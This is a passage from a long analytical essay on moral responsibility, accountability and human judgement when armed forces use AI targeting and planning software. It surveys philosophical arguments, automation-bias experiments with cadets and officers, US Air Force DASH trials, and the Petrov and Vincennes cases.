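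As an example of what happens without integrators, Müller and colleagues cite a group chat on the messaging app Signal in which senior American officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen. The group included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. The encryption worked and nobody hacked the app. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have noticed the danger of using an ordinary phone app to discuss an attack.

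When many people share responsibility, each can blame someone else. The developer might say the army used the program in the wrong region, the army might say the developer never mentioned that limitation, and the commander might say both had approved it. An army can reduce this problem by recording in advance who certifies what, and for which conditions.

### Would fewer deaths be worth a gap?

There might still be nobody to blame for some deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap need not be a problem. Matthias himself describes a gap that seems harmless. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because signals take 20 minutes to arrive, people accept that nobody was at fault and the public bears the cost.

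Refusing to use a machine can also lead to civilian deaths. If human officers would mistakenly kill ten civilians in a campaign and a targeting system would kill three, insisting on the officers would lead to seven more deaths, and the main benefit would be having someone to blame. Filler argues that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may have dirty hands too.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, accepts that autonomous weapons may sometimes kill innocent people without anyone being blameworthy. But he requires that the risk to non-combatants be lower than it would be from a force without these weapons, and as low as is technologically feasible. He would therefore reject a system that reduced expected deaths from 20 soldiers and 10 civilians to 5 soldiers and 12 civilians, because it would shift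 risk onto civilians even though it would save 13 lives overall.

Sparrow also replies that if courts can never identify who is responsible for war crimes, this will have disastrous effects on how people fight. An army that compared ten deaths with three over a single campaign would miss any such effect. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and it would have to be large to outweigh a clear and lasting reduction in civilian deaths.

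### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even if a machine chose its targets perfectly. In outline:

1. Anyone who takes a life in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the enemy threatens others and force is necessary to stop him.
2. A machine does not act for reasons, even if its choices match those that good reasons would support.
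3. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill.

Other considerations, such as saving lives, could outweigh this objection. Its first premise is supported by an imagined case in which a racist joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates, and then obeys every rule. Most people would prefer another soldier in his place, even if both would shoot exactly the same enemies.

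But the racist has a bad motive and a machine presumably has none, so a closer comparison is a soldier who follows the rules perfectly and feels nothing about killing. Many people would be uneasy about him too, though perhaps only because they would not trust him to behave as well next time. If so, they are worried about his reliability, and an army can test a machine's reliability.

Another reply is that the relevant reasons belong to whoever orders the attack. Filler points out that nobody has ever required a rifle or a cruise missile to have intentions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the argument that machines lack reasons and Sparrow's argument about responsibility, and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One difficulty is that both arguments require a machine to be enough of an agent to make its own decisions, but not enough of one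 to have reasons or bear responsibility. If the machine is only a complicated tool, the reasons that count should be those of the people who use it.

This reply works best when those people have reasons that fit the particular attack. A commander who fires a missile at a headquarters knows why she wants to destroy it, but an officer who approves a name on a list may know only that the software gave it a high score. A score can be good evidence, but a person is a lawful target because of what he is or what he is doing. If the officer could not say what that is, her approval does not supply the reason missing from the machine's choice.

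### Respect for the people harmed

In a related argument, Sparrow argues that an army treats its victims "like vermin" if no one accepts responsibility for killing them. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He returns to respect in *Robots and respect* (2016), which assesses the case against autonomous weapons more fully.

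A response to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this regard from weapons people already accept. An artillery crew, for example, fires at a map reference and may never learn who was there. Sparrow could reply that some existing weapons are also disrespectful, as he says of anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction. He would find it harder to say this of all artillery, since he treats artillery as the ordinary case in which an officer can bear responsibility.

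The relatives' claim to an explanation is harder to dismiss. Families of the patients in the clinic could ask why the commander thought the post was worth the risk to the patients' lives. The system's 85 per cent score would explain why she believed the post was there, but not why that probability was high enough to act on or why she did not wait for another look.

Software might help her answer. Filler notes that a system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, often more objectively than people remember them. He calls this traceability and distinguishes it from accountability, because somebody still has to answer for what the record shows. A language model could draft a fluent justification for the strike, but the families would not know whether it described what had led to their relatives' deaths.

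### Acting in the public's name

The argument from authorisation is about the relationship between an army and the public it serves. It can be stated as follows:

1. Armed forces use force in the name of a public.
2. When the rules leave a choice open, the public has not yet decided the matter, so whoever does decide it must be answerable to the public.
3. To be answerable, someone must hold an office in which others can demand reasons, and which they can take away.
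4. So an office-holder must answer for the choices that the rules leave open.

An officer who obeys a ban on attacking hospitals is carrying out a decision that a state has already made. But no legislature has decided how many civilian lives an officer may risk to destroy a particular bridge. If a company's engineers set the weights that a program uses to rank such strikes, people who hold no public office have partly made that decision.

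The conclusion is that an office-holder must answer for the choice, which is possible without making it personally each time. A parliament could debate and approve the weights, and a minister could then answer for every strike that followed. This would arguably be more democratic than leaving the choice to hundreds of officers whose own ratios nobody has asked about. But members of parliament would have to understand what they were approving, and the army would probably want to keep the weights secret from the enemy.

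Müller and colleagues explain why it is difficult for the public to judge an AI system by its results when leaders use it to decide whether to start a war. If leaders attack first because software classified enemy troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can establish afterwards whether the invasion would have come. The public therefore has to judge the leaders partly by the reasons they give. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to a single strike on a command post that might have moved.

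Democratic authority also has limits. The people a strike harms usually belong to a different public, which never authorised the officer who ordered it. A majority can authorise cruelty, so a strike can have full democratic backing and still be morally wrong. A human decision-maker also makes little difference if officials classify every report on civilian deaths and ministers refuse to discuss them.

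### Schmitt on decisions without a rule

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) made a radical argument about decisions that rules do not settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he held that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and cannot govern an extreme emergency, because lawmakers cannot foresee what it will involve or what will be needed to end it. No rule can therefore determine when an exception to it should be made. Some person or institution has to decide, and Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever does so. His view is known as decisionism because it bases law on such a decision rather than on a further rule.

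Schmitt's critics took this to mean that the sovereign may decide on a whim. Jacques (2016) disagrees in *Law, Decision, Necessity*. She cites Schmitt's 1912 book about judges, where he called a decision correct if another judge would have made the same one. She argues that his sovereign likewise looks to the existing legal order for direction, although that order does not dictate the decision. The reasonable commander standard is similar, but it requires only that another commander could have made the same choice.

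Jacques then interprets Schmitt using the work of the sociologist Max Weber, whose lecture on politics Schmitt attended in 1919. Weber said that a civil servant's honour lies in conscientiously carrying out orders, even those he thinks wrong, on his superior's responsibility, but a political leader "acts exclusively on his own responsibility". Weber also distinguished an ethics of conviction, in which a believer does what is right and can leave the results to God, from an ethics of responsibility, in which a politician has to answer for the consequences. Jacques sees Schmitt's sovereign as being in the politician's position, because no rule can guarantee that the sovereign's decision is correct.

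Schmitt and Weber were not writing about software, but their ideas suggest this argument:

1. If no rule settles a decision, the decider cannot pass responsibility for it to a rule.
2. So whoever decides has to take responsibility personally.
3. A machine cannot do this.
4. So a person has to decide.

The main objection to decisionism is that it frees the decider from the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies to Schmitt. Law can specify who has the power to decide without specifying the right decision. It can also set conditions for declaring an emergency and limit what officials may do in one. Many modern democracies seem to have nobody who could suspend the law altogether, yet they plainly have legal systems.

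Jacques concedes that a theory of decisions free from norms cannot rule out "radical evil". Schmitt himself sided with the Nazis after 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, and remained unrepentant after the war. Leaders may sincerely feel the weight of a decision and still do terrible things, so other people need the power to investigate and punish them.

A military commander is not a sovereign in any case, because the law still applies while she chooses and limits her to the actions it permits. But Weber's point about responsibility does not depend on Schmitt's view of law. If neither doctrine nor software required the strike on the building beside the clinic, the commander cannot excuse it by saying that she followed either of them. However, she could take responsibility for delegating a type of decision as well as for making each one herself, so the third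 premise supports the conclusion less strongly than it seems to.

### Approving a plan that nobody can assess

Simpson argues that keeping a person in the loop, with the power to accept or reject what software recommends, may not make that person responsible, although all four arguments seem to favour doing so. His example is a 2016 match in the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game shocked expert commentators, and one later said that people never play it because it is bad. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. It won the game, and later the series by four games to one.

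Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to show it too. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town, even though doctrine says to send soldiers on foot because tanks are easy to ambush there. It may have inferred that the streets are almost certainly empty and that only a tank can reach a crucial bridge in time, but the commander may not be able to see this reasoning. She may lose a decisive advantage if she refuses, or the tank and its crew if she agrees and the system is wrong.

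Simpson argues that she cannot judge the plan on its merits because it contradicts the principles she would use to judge it. She can only go on the system's general reliability, which the people who tested and approved it had to establish. If she used the system as they instructed, she deserves neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one. Responsibility passes mainly to the institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. Simpson applies the same reasoning to unsurprising recommendations, and predicts a "post-heroic era of warfare" above the lowest tactical levels.

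He also describes a case where the problem is speed. A sailor must hold down a button while an automatic gun shoots at 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. She is in the loop, because the gun stops if she lets go. But she cannot assess each target, so it would be unfair to hold her individually liable for a mistake.

Simpson is convincing about the sailor but goes too far about commanders. A commander who cannot tell why a plan should work can often still tell whom it would endanger. She can find out whether the clinic has patients and whether a slower plan would spare them. She still has a legal duty to take precautions when an institution has certified the software. She is responsible for these checks even if she is not responsible for the quality of the tactics.

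A commander can also ask what goal the system has been given. AlphaGo's designers had it maximise the chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. Simpson observes that this choice matters little in Go but a similar one could matter greatly in real life. A program that maximises the chance of taking a bridge may recommend a plan that kills many more people to raise that chance by one percentage point. The commander can see that someone has set the wrong goal without following the program's reasoning.

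The institutions behind the system also cannot know everything they would need to know. Simpson acknowledges that a system's record in training does not settle whether to trust it against a real enemy. Filler concludes that an army should not use a system it cannot reliably understand in the circumstances, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be ethically better. Choosing the simpler system would mean giving up some of the brilliance that Simpson expects to win battles, and an army will be reluctant to do that if it believes its enemy has a brilliant system.

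### When the operator takes the blame

The institutions that approved an automated system are not always held responsible when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She found that people may wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had little control over the system. She named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner were in this position.

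Simpson warns that armed forces could find it useful to have a soldier nominally approve every strike. They could then blame her for an unlawful one and avoid blame themselves. He calls this exploitative because she lacks the time or the awareness of the situation to make an informed decision.

A rule that a person must approve every strike may therefore close the responsibility gap by making the wrong person answerable. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, when he described research on cockpit displays in which AI would interpret radar data and show the pilot icons marking other aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot would make the final decision to fire, but Sparrow doubted that the pilot would be responsible if the icons were wrong.

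An inquiry into such a case would need to establish whether the operator had the time and evidence to disagree with the system, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed. A junior analyst who has twenty seconds for each target, and whose superiors reprimand her for delays, has very little control, and much less than the colonel who set that pace. The colonel may claim that he could not understand the technology, so that the blame falls on people below him. Filler uses the term "moral car wash" for this use of technology by senior leaders.

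### An illusion of legitimacy

Villar is concerned with how the public interprets human approval. She wrote after the AI company Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. She thinks such a refusal may be ethically valuable, but objects to the suggestion that the mere presence of a human is the main safeguard.

Villar bases her argument on a distinction between control, which includes being able to intervene in time, and judgement, which means assessing in context whether an attack is lawful. A system that only gathers and displays information leaves this assessment to its user. A system that produces target profiles has already selected which features count as important, and gives the user a conclusion without the context needed to check it. The user can still refuse, and so has control, but approval becomes a "nominal input" made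 without legal or moral reflection. The public sees that a person authorised the strike and assumes that the person took due care, which gives the strike a legitimacy that Villar calls illusory.

Public acceptance can increase without the other kinds of legitimacy increasing. For example, adding an approval button could make people more comfortable with a strike without making it more lawful or easier to justify to the people it harms. The button would also not improve democratic accountability if the officer who pressed it could not explain the choice.

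Villar overstates how much target profiles prevent judgement. An officer with an hour and live video of the street to assess one nominated building can recover much of the missing context, but probably cannot do so for forty buildings in the same hour. Villar also describes the growing use of decision support systems as an attempt to make controversial weapons look legitimate, but gives no direct evidence of that motive. Armies have other reasons to buy these systems, including the speed and volume of their analysis.

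Villar supports her claim about public opinion with research on legitimacy in general, not with survey figures about AI. A survey experiment could test the claim by describing the same strike to three randomly chosen groups of people. One group would read that software chose the target alone, a second that an officer approved it, and a third that the officer approved it after looking at it for twenty seconds. If the last two groups were equally reassured, that would support her view that the public responds to the presence of a human, not to what the human does.

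## What do experiments show about people who decide with machine advice?

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendations makes decisions safer only if she rejects the bad ones and still accepts the good ones. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving people a quick task and some advice, then counting how often the advice changes their answers.

### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers divide it into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A sentry makes an error of commission by firing on a fishing boat because the screen marks it as hostile, and an error of omission by ignoring a boat full of gunmen because the screen is blank.

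Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in a DARPA test some years ago, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help him because he was convinced it would endanger him. Whether this was algorithm aversion depends on whether he was right about the danger.

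For the same reason, counting how often people accept advice cannot show whether they made either mistake. Suppose a system gives two officers ten recommendations each, seven of them right, and each officer accepts seven. One may have accepted the seven right ones, while the other accepted four right ones and all three wrong ones, making both mistakes.

To tell the mistakes apart, an experimenter needs a task with a known answer and control over when the advice is wrong. Participants answer, receive advice that is right or wrong at random, and may then change their answer. There are four possible results:

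| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

A careful experimenter tells some participants that the advice comes from a machine and others that the same advice comes from a human analyst. If both groups follow it equally often, they are deferring to advice in general rather than to machines in particular.

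### From nine countries to West Point

The largest experiment of this kind on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They found that automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the same is true of soldiers, a short course on AI could do more harm than good.

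Horowitz and Kahn had tested the general public, who will not choose military targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Kahn and colleagues looked for the two mistakes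 only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent.

These percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice when they get it, because they are shares of all the trials counted, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model estimates that cadets followed the advice in 8.3 per cent of the trials where it was wrong, and the public in 18.2 per cent. A typical cadet therefore followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, not the one in twenty-five that the share of all trials suggests.

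The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting right advice if they did not switch to it, and they acknowledge that some may simply have been confident in their first answer. There may be a bigger problem with which trials they counted. With 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The table of results has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the 44 per cent mostly reflects agreement, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often cadets reject good advice.

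The automation bias result does not have this problem, because only participants who started with the right answer could switch to a wrong one.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. But in the statistical model, being at West Point predicted whether a participant would follow wrong advice, and background in AI did not. Something else about the cadets may therefore explain the difference, such as their training in decision-making, the academy's selection of applicants or how hard they tried. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The model adjusts for practice scores, but such a low score suggests that many members of the public had not mastered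 the task or did not care much about it.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst.

The experimenters had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other. It is sensible for officers to respond to a system's test record, and armies want them to. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested a system would therefore mislead its careful officers more than its careless ones.

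The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who received a little course credit. They were students rather than officers with targeting experience. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. However, willingness to take a machine's advice might depend on it. The researchers also could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

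Two features of the design may have made the cadets look more resistant than they would be at work. First, they committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst with a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first. Second, the advice was wrong about half the time, and a real system with that record would soon be withdrawn. People find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes, so improving a system can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made more errors from automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

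### Advice about whom to kill

Deciding whether to shoot at an aircraft is a further step after identifying it. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants judged under uncertainty whether images showed enemy combatants or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion, and the experimenters had it disagree at random.

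Participants reversed their own identifications when the robot disagreed, whichever version of it they dealt with. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most human-looking robot slightly more than the least human-looking one.

The robot's disagreement contained no information, so deferring to it could only make participants who had done better than chance less accurate. They did not necessarily reason badly, because someone who has only glimpsed a scene and thinks the robot saw it better has good grounds to reconsider. The experiments show that people can trust a machine far more than they should when they have no good way to check it. The cadets could check the advice in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, which may be one reason they resisted it better. This comparison is only suggestive, because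 the two experiments also used different people, tasks and kinds of advice.

An officer can endanger civilians by wrongly deferring to a machine or by wrongly rejecting its advice. If a system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an officer who defers to it may kill someone she would have spared. If the system correctly identifies a civilian, an officer who rejects its advice may kill that person. Training that only warns officers against trusting machines could reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

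### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers are more senior than cadets, who will not decide for many years which systems an army uses. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate a series of descriptions whose features vary at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects the ratings without asking about it directly.

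Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians and friendly soldiers died or survived, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

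Greater precision raised officers' trust, which averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the lowest. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control and when international rules applied. Lushenko suggests that international oversight may appeal to officers partly because it spreads the blame for civilian deaths.

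He argues that these results contradict earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers have sensible opinions about which machines deserve trust, but not that they act on those opinions when they are tired and a target is about to move.

The scenario is also a poor match for the decisions that interest Lushenko, which concern strategy and whether to use force. Officers rated a technology that might fly, drive or orbit and might carry out strikes. They also knew how many people had died, which a commander does not know when deciding whether to trust a recommendation. The experiment is better evidence of what officers would want from a new system than of how they would use one in a crisis.

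### The Air Force's trials of planning software

The experiments so far tested advice about facts, but the US Air Force has been testing software that proposes what to do, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, industry teams and an Air Force team watch battle managers at work, write software to help them, and compare the results of people using it with those of people working without it.

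After the first trial in 2025, an Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that the software's errors were "on par with human error". Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* quotes Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, as saying average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been.

The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a given target. The software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the people took 16 minutes to produce three, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone. That is about 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast per option, which explains the larger figure in a report by Breaking Defense (2025). But some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, Claude said it proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather.

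The U.S. Department of War's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable. According to it, the software was about as accurate as people. One program's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than an officer could read, so the software or its designers would have to select the few she sees.

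The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, such as a route for a bomber with the refuelling and electronic support it needs. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force press release, reports that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Of the best program's plans, 97 per cent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

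This is an impressive result, but it has several weaknesses:

- It compares the best program with people's typical performance. The release gives no figure for the average program or for the best human team.
- The Air Force scored the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The press release does not say what made a plan viable, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software.
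- The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caught out the software in the previous trial. Staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Even without these problems, the result would show only that software can produce workable plans. A plan to bomb the building beside the clinic could be workable, with enough fuel, the right bomb and a safe route home, and still be wrong to carry out. The trial left people to decide whether a plan was right, and the published results do not show how well they decided.

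Later events have added little on this point. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three programs that in turn identified objects, matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and generated courses of action. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), but the Air Force was still analysing the data. Linking programs also lets errors accumulate. If each of three programs were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 91 per cent of the time. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, which covers a later DASH event, mentions data on operators' workload but gives no figures for the quality of plans.

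Operators' trust rose during the third trial. One lieutenant who began as a sceptic said the software's proposals were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her description suggests healthy caution. But rising trust is good only if it rises more for the better programs than for the worse ones, and the release doesn't include that comparison.

### Is a team better than its best member?

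Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, teams tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. This evidence comes from other fields, and it is less encouraging than Frost's expectation that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. Lushenko cites the study as a reason to doubt that trust in a machine will produce better decisions.

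An officer and a machine can fall short as a team when they disagree. Suppose the officer correctly identifies 80 per cent of targets and the machine 90 per cent, each answer is either yes or no, and their errors are independent. They will both be right 72 per cent of the time and both wrong 2 per cent of the time. In the other 26 per cent of cases they will disagree, and someone has to decide which answer to accept.

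An officer who always knew whether to trust her own judgement or the machine's would be right 98 per cent of the time. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would be right 85 per cent of the time, which is better than she does alone but worse than the machine. To beat the machine, she has to settle about 70 per cent of the disagreements correctly. She can do that only if she has information the machine lacks or knows when it tends to fail.

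A team's success therefore depends largely on what the officer knows about the machine's weaknesses. Telling her it is 90 per cent accurate overall would only give her a reason to follow it every time. It would help more to tell her that it often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers when there is snow on the ground.

The average across 106 experiments may not hold in a military headquarters, because few of the experiments resembled military work and the systems in them are now old. Better machines might make the problem worse, because an officer who is far less accurate than the machine has less to add and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. But this applies only where accuracy is the right measure. If the machine predicts that a building is a command post and the officer decides whether destroying it is worth the civilian deaths, they are doing different jobs, so nobody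 can rank them by accuracy.

### Does using software weaken skill?

An officer who relies on software for years may lose the ability to recognise the software's errors. The best evidence for this comes from medicine and aviation.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

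Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were still fairly good at handling the controls and scanning the instruments, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing when an instrument had failed.

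If the same is true of officers, the skills most at risk are those that planning software takes over, such as working out what the enemy could do next. Dorsey and Johnson both fear that commanders will lose practice at making decisions, and these studies make that more plausible, though they don't measure it. Finding growths and tracking an aircraft's position give clear feedback, but weighing civilian lives against military advantage gives so little that an officer could get worse at it without her or anyone else noticing.

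### Tasks with answers and decisions without them

Most of these experiments measure calibration, which means trusting advice as much as its accuracy deserves. Experimenters can measure this only if they know the right answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the usual design. In one study, participants sorted items from a production line into faulty and sound, with an aid that gave its own assessment. After each decision they learned whether the item was faulty, so they could find out how accurate they and the aid were.

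Calibration matters in war because many military questions have factual answers, such as whether a building is a command post. An officer who relies on a machine's false estimate of 85 per cent because she has not looked at the drone footage makes the same kind of mistake as a cadet who misidentifies an aircraft.

But suppose the figures are accurate, and the software recommends a strike to a commander who had meant to hold fire. She changes her mind. She may have deferred to the machine, or the recommendation may have made her think of something important, such as the soldiers the enemy would kill if the post survived. An experimenter cannot count her decision as automation bias, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. The definitions of both mistakes depend on the advice being right or wrong, so they do not apply to decisions on which reasonable commanders may differ.

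The experiments also give participants little of what commanders use to exercise judgement. The cadets could choose "friendly" or "enemy" but could not ask for another look, warn the pilot or consult a colleague. A commander works with a staff, some of whom may have seen the software's output before she does.

### A better experiment

An experimenter can measure how much software influences a decision that the rules do not settle, without knowing which decision is right. Several hundred serving officers could each decide whether to strike the building beside the clinic, using the same footage, figures and rules. The experimenter would truthfully tell them that the software's recommendation used only the information they had been given. A randomly chosen half would see a recommendation to strike, and the other half would see a recommendation to hold fire.

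If 60 per cent of the first group struck and 40 per cent of the second, at least about one officer in five would have decided differently with the opposite recommendation. Nobody could say which of these officers were wrong, but their army would learn how far the software was shifting decisions that the army believed its officers were making.

Comparison groups would help explain the result. One would see the facts with no recommendation, and another would get the same recommendation from a human staff officer. To test whether committing to an answer makes people less easily swayed, some participants would record a provisional decision before seeing the advice and others would see the advice first.

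The footage could also contain something the software's summary omits, such as an ambulance arriving at the clinic. This would test for errors of omission, and for the ability to notice what matters without being told to look for it. The experimenter could record whether officers did anything not on the software's list, such as telephoning the clinic.

To learn whether advice changes officers' values or only their view of the facts, the experimenter could ask them, some weeks before the experiment, how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target. An officer who said nine times worse should strike only when the probability that the target is valid exceeds 90 per cent. If she then struck at 85 per cent, she might have a good reason, and the experimenter should ask her for it. A panel of commanders and lawyers could then rate the officers' reasons without knowing who had used software.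 The panel members would disagree about some cases, and the researchers should publish those disagreements along with the average, as DARPA's triage programme tried to do by comparing machines with a range of experts.

Kahn and colleagues suggest testing other ranks and services, and running experiments with teams. Teams are especially important for planning software, since a junior analyst who doubts a recommendation also has to persuade a colonel. Loss of skill would take longer to study. An experimenter could randomly assign some headquarters to train with the software for a year and others to train without it, then have both groups plan an operation without it.

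## What do real cases show about human judgement beside automated systems?

Unlike in an experiment, nobody in a war can choose when a machine's advice will be wrong, and the armed forces involved usually hold most of the evidence. But real cases include fear, exhaustion and an enemy, which surveys cannot reproduce. Two of the best-known cases come from the Cold War, and people draw opposite lessons from them.

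### Petrov and the false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

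Petrov later explained his reasons to the journalist David Hoffman, who retold the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although it could not yet have seen missiles so far away. He also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had been far from certain.

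Petrov's reasoning was better than "gut feeling" suggests. Suppose the satellites gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000. In 100,000 nights there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so any given alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be false. These figures are invented, and Petrov had no real ones. But he knew that surprise attacks are extremely rare and that five missiles would be a strange way to start a nuclear war, and the system took neither into account.

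In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Petrov mainly made a better prediction than the machine. Whether missiles were on their way was a question of fact. His values mattered when he decided how sure he had to be before calling the warning false.

The case shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake by using knowledge the machine lacks. It does not show how often people do so, since the alarm became famous because Petrov was right. Nobody can test whether he prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several sources. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide might have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way.

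### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian air force used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died.

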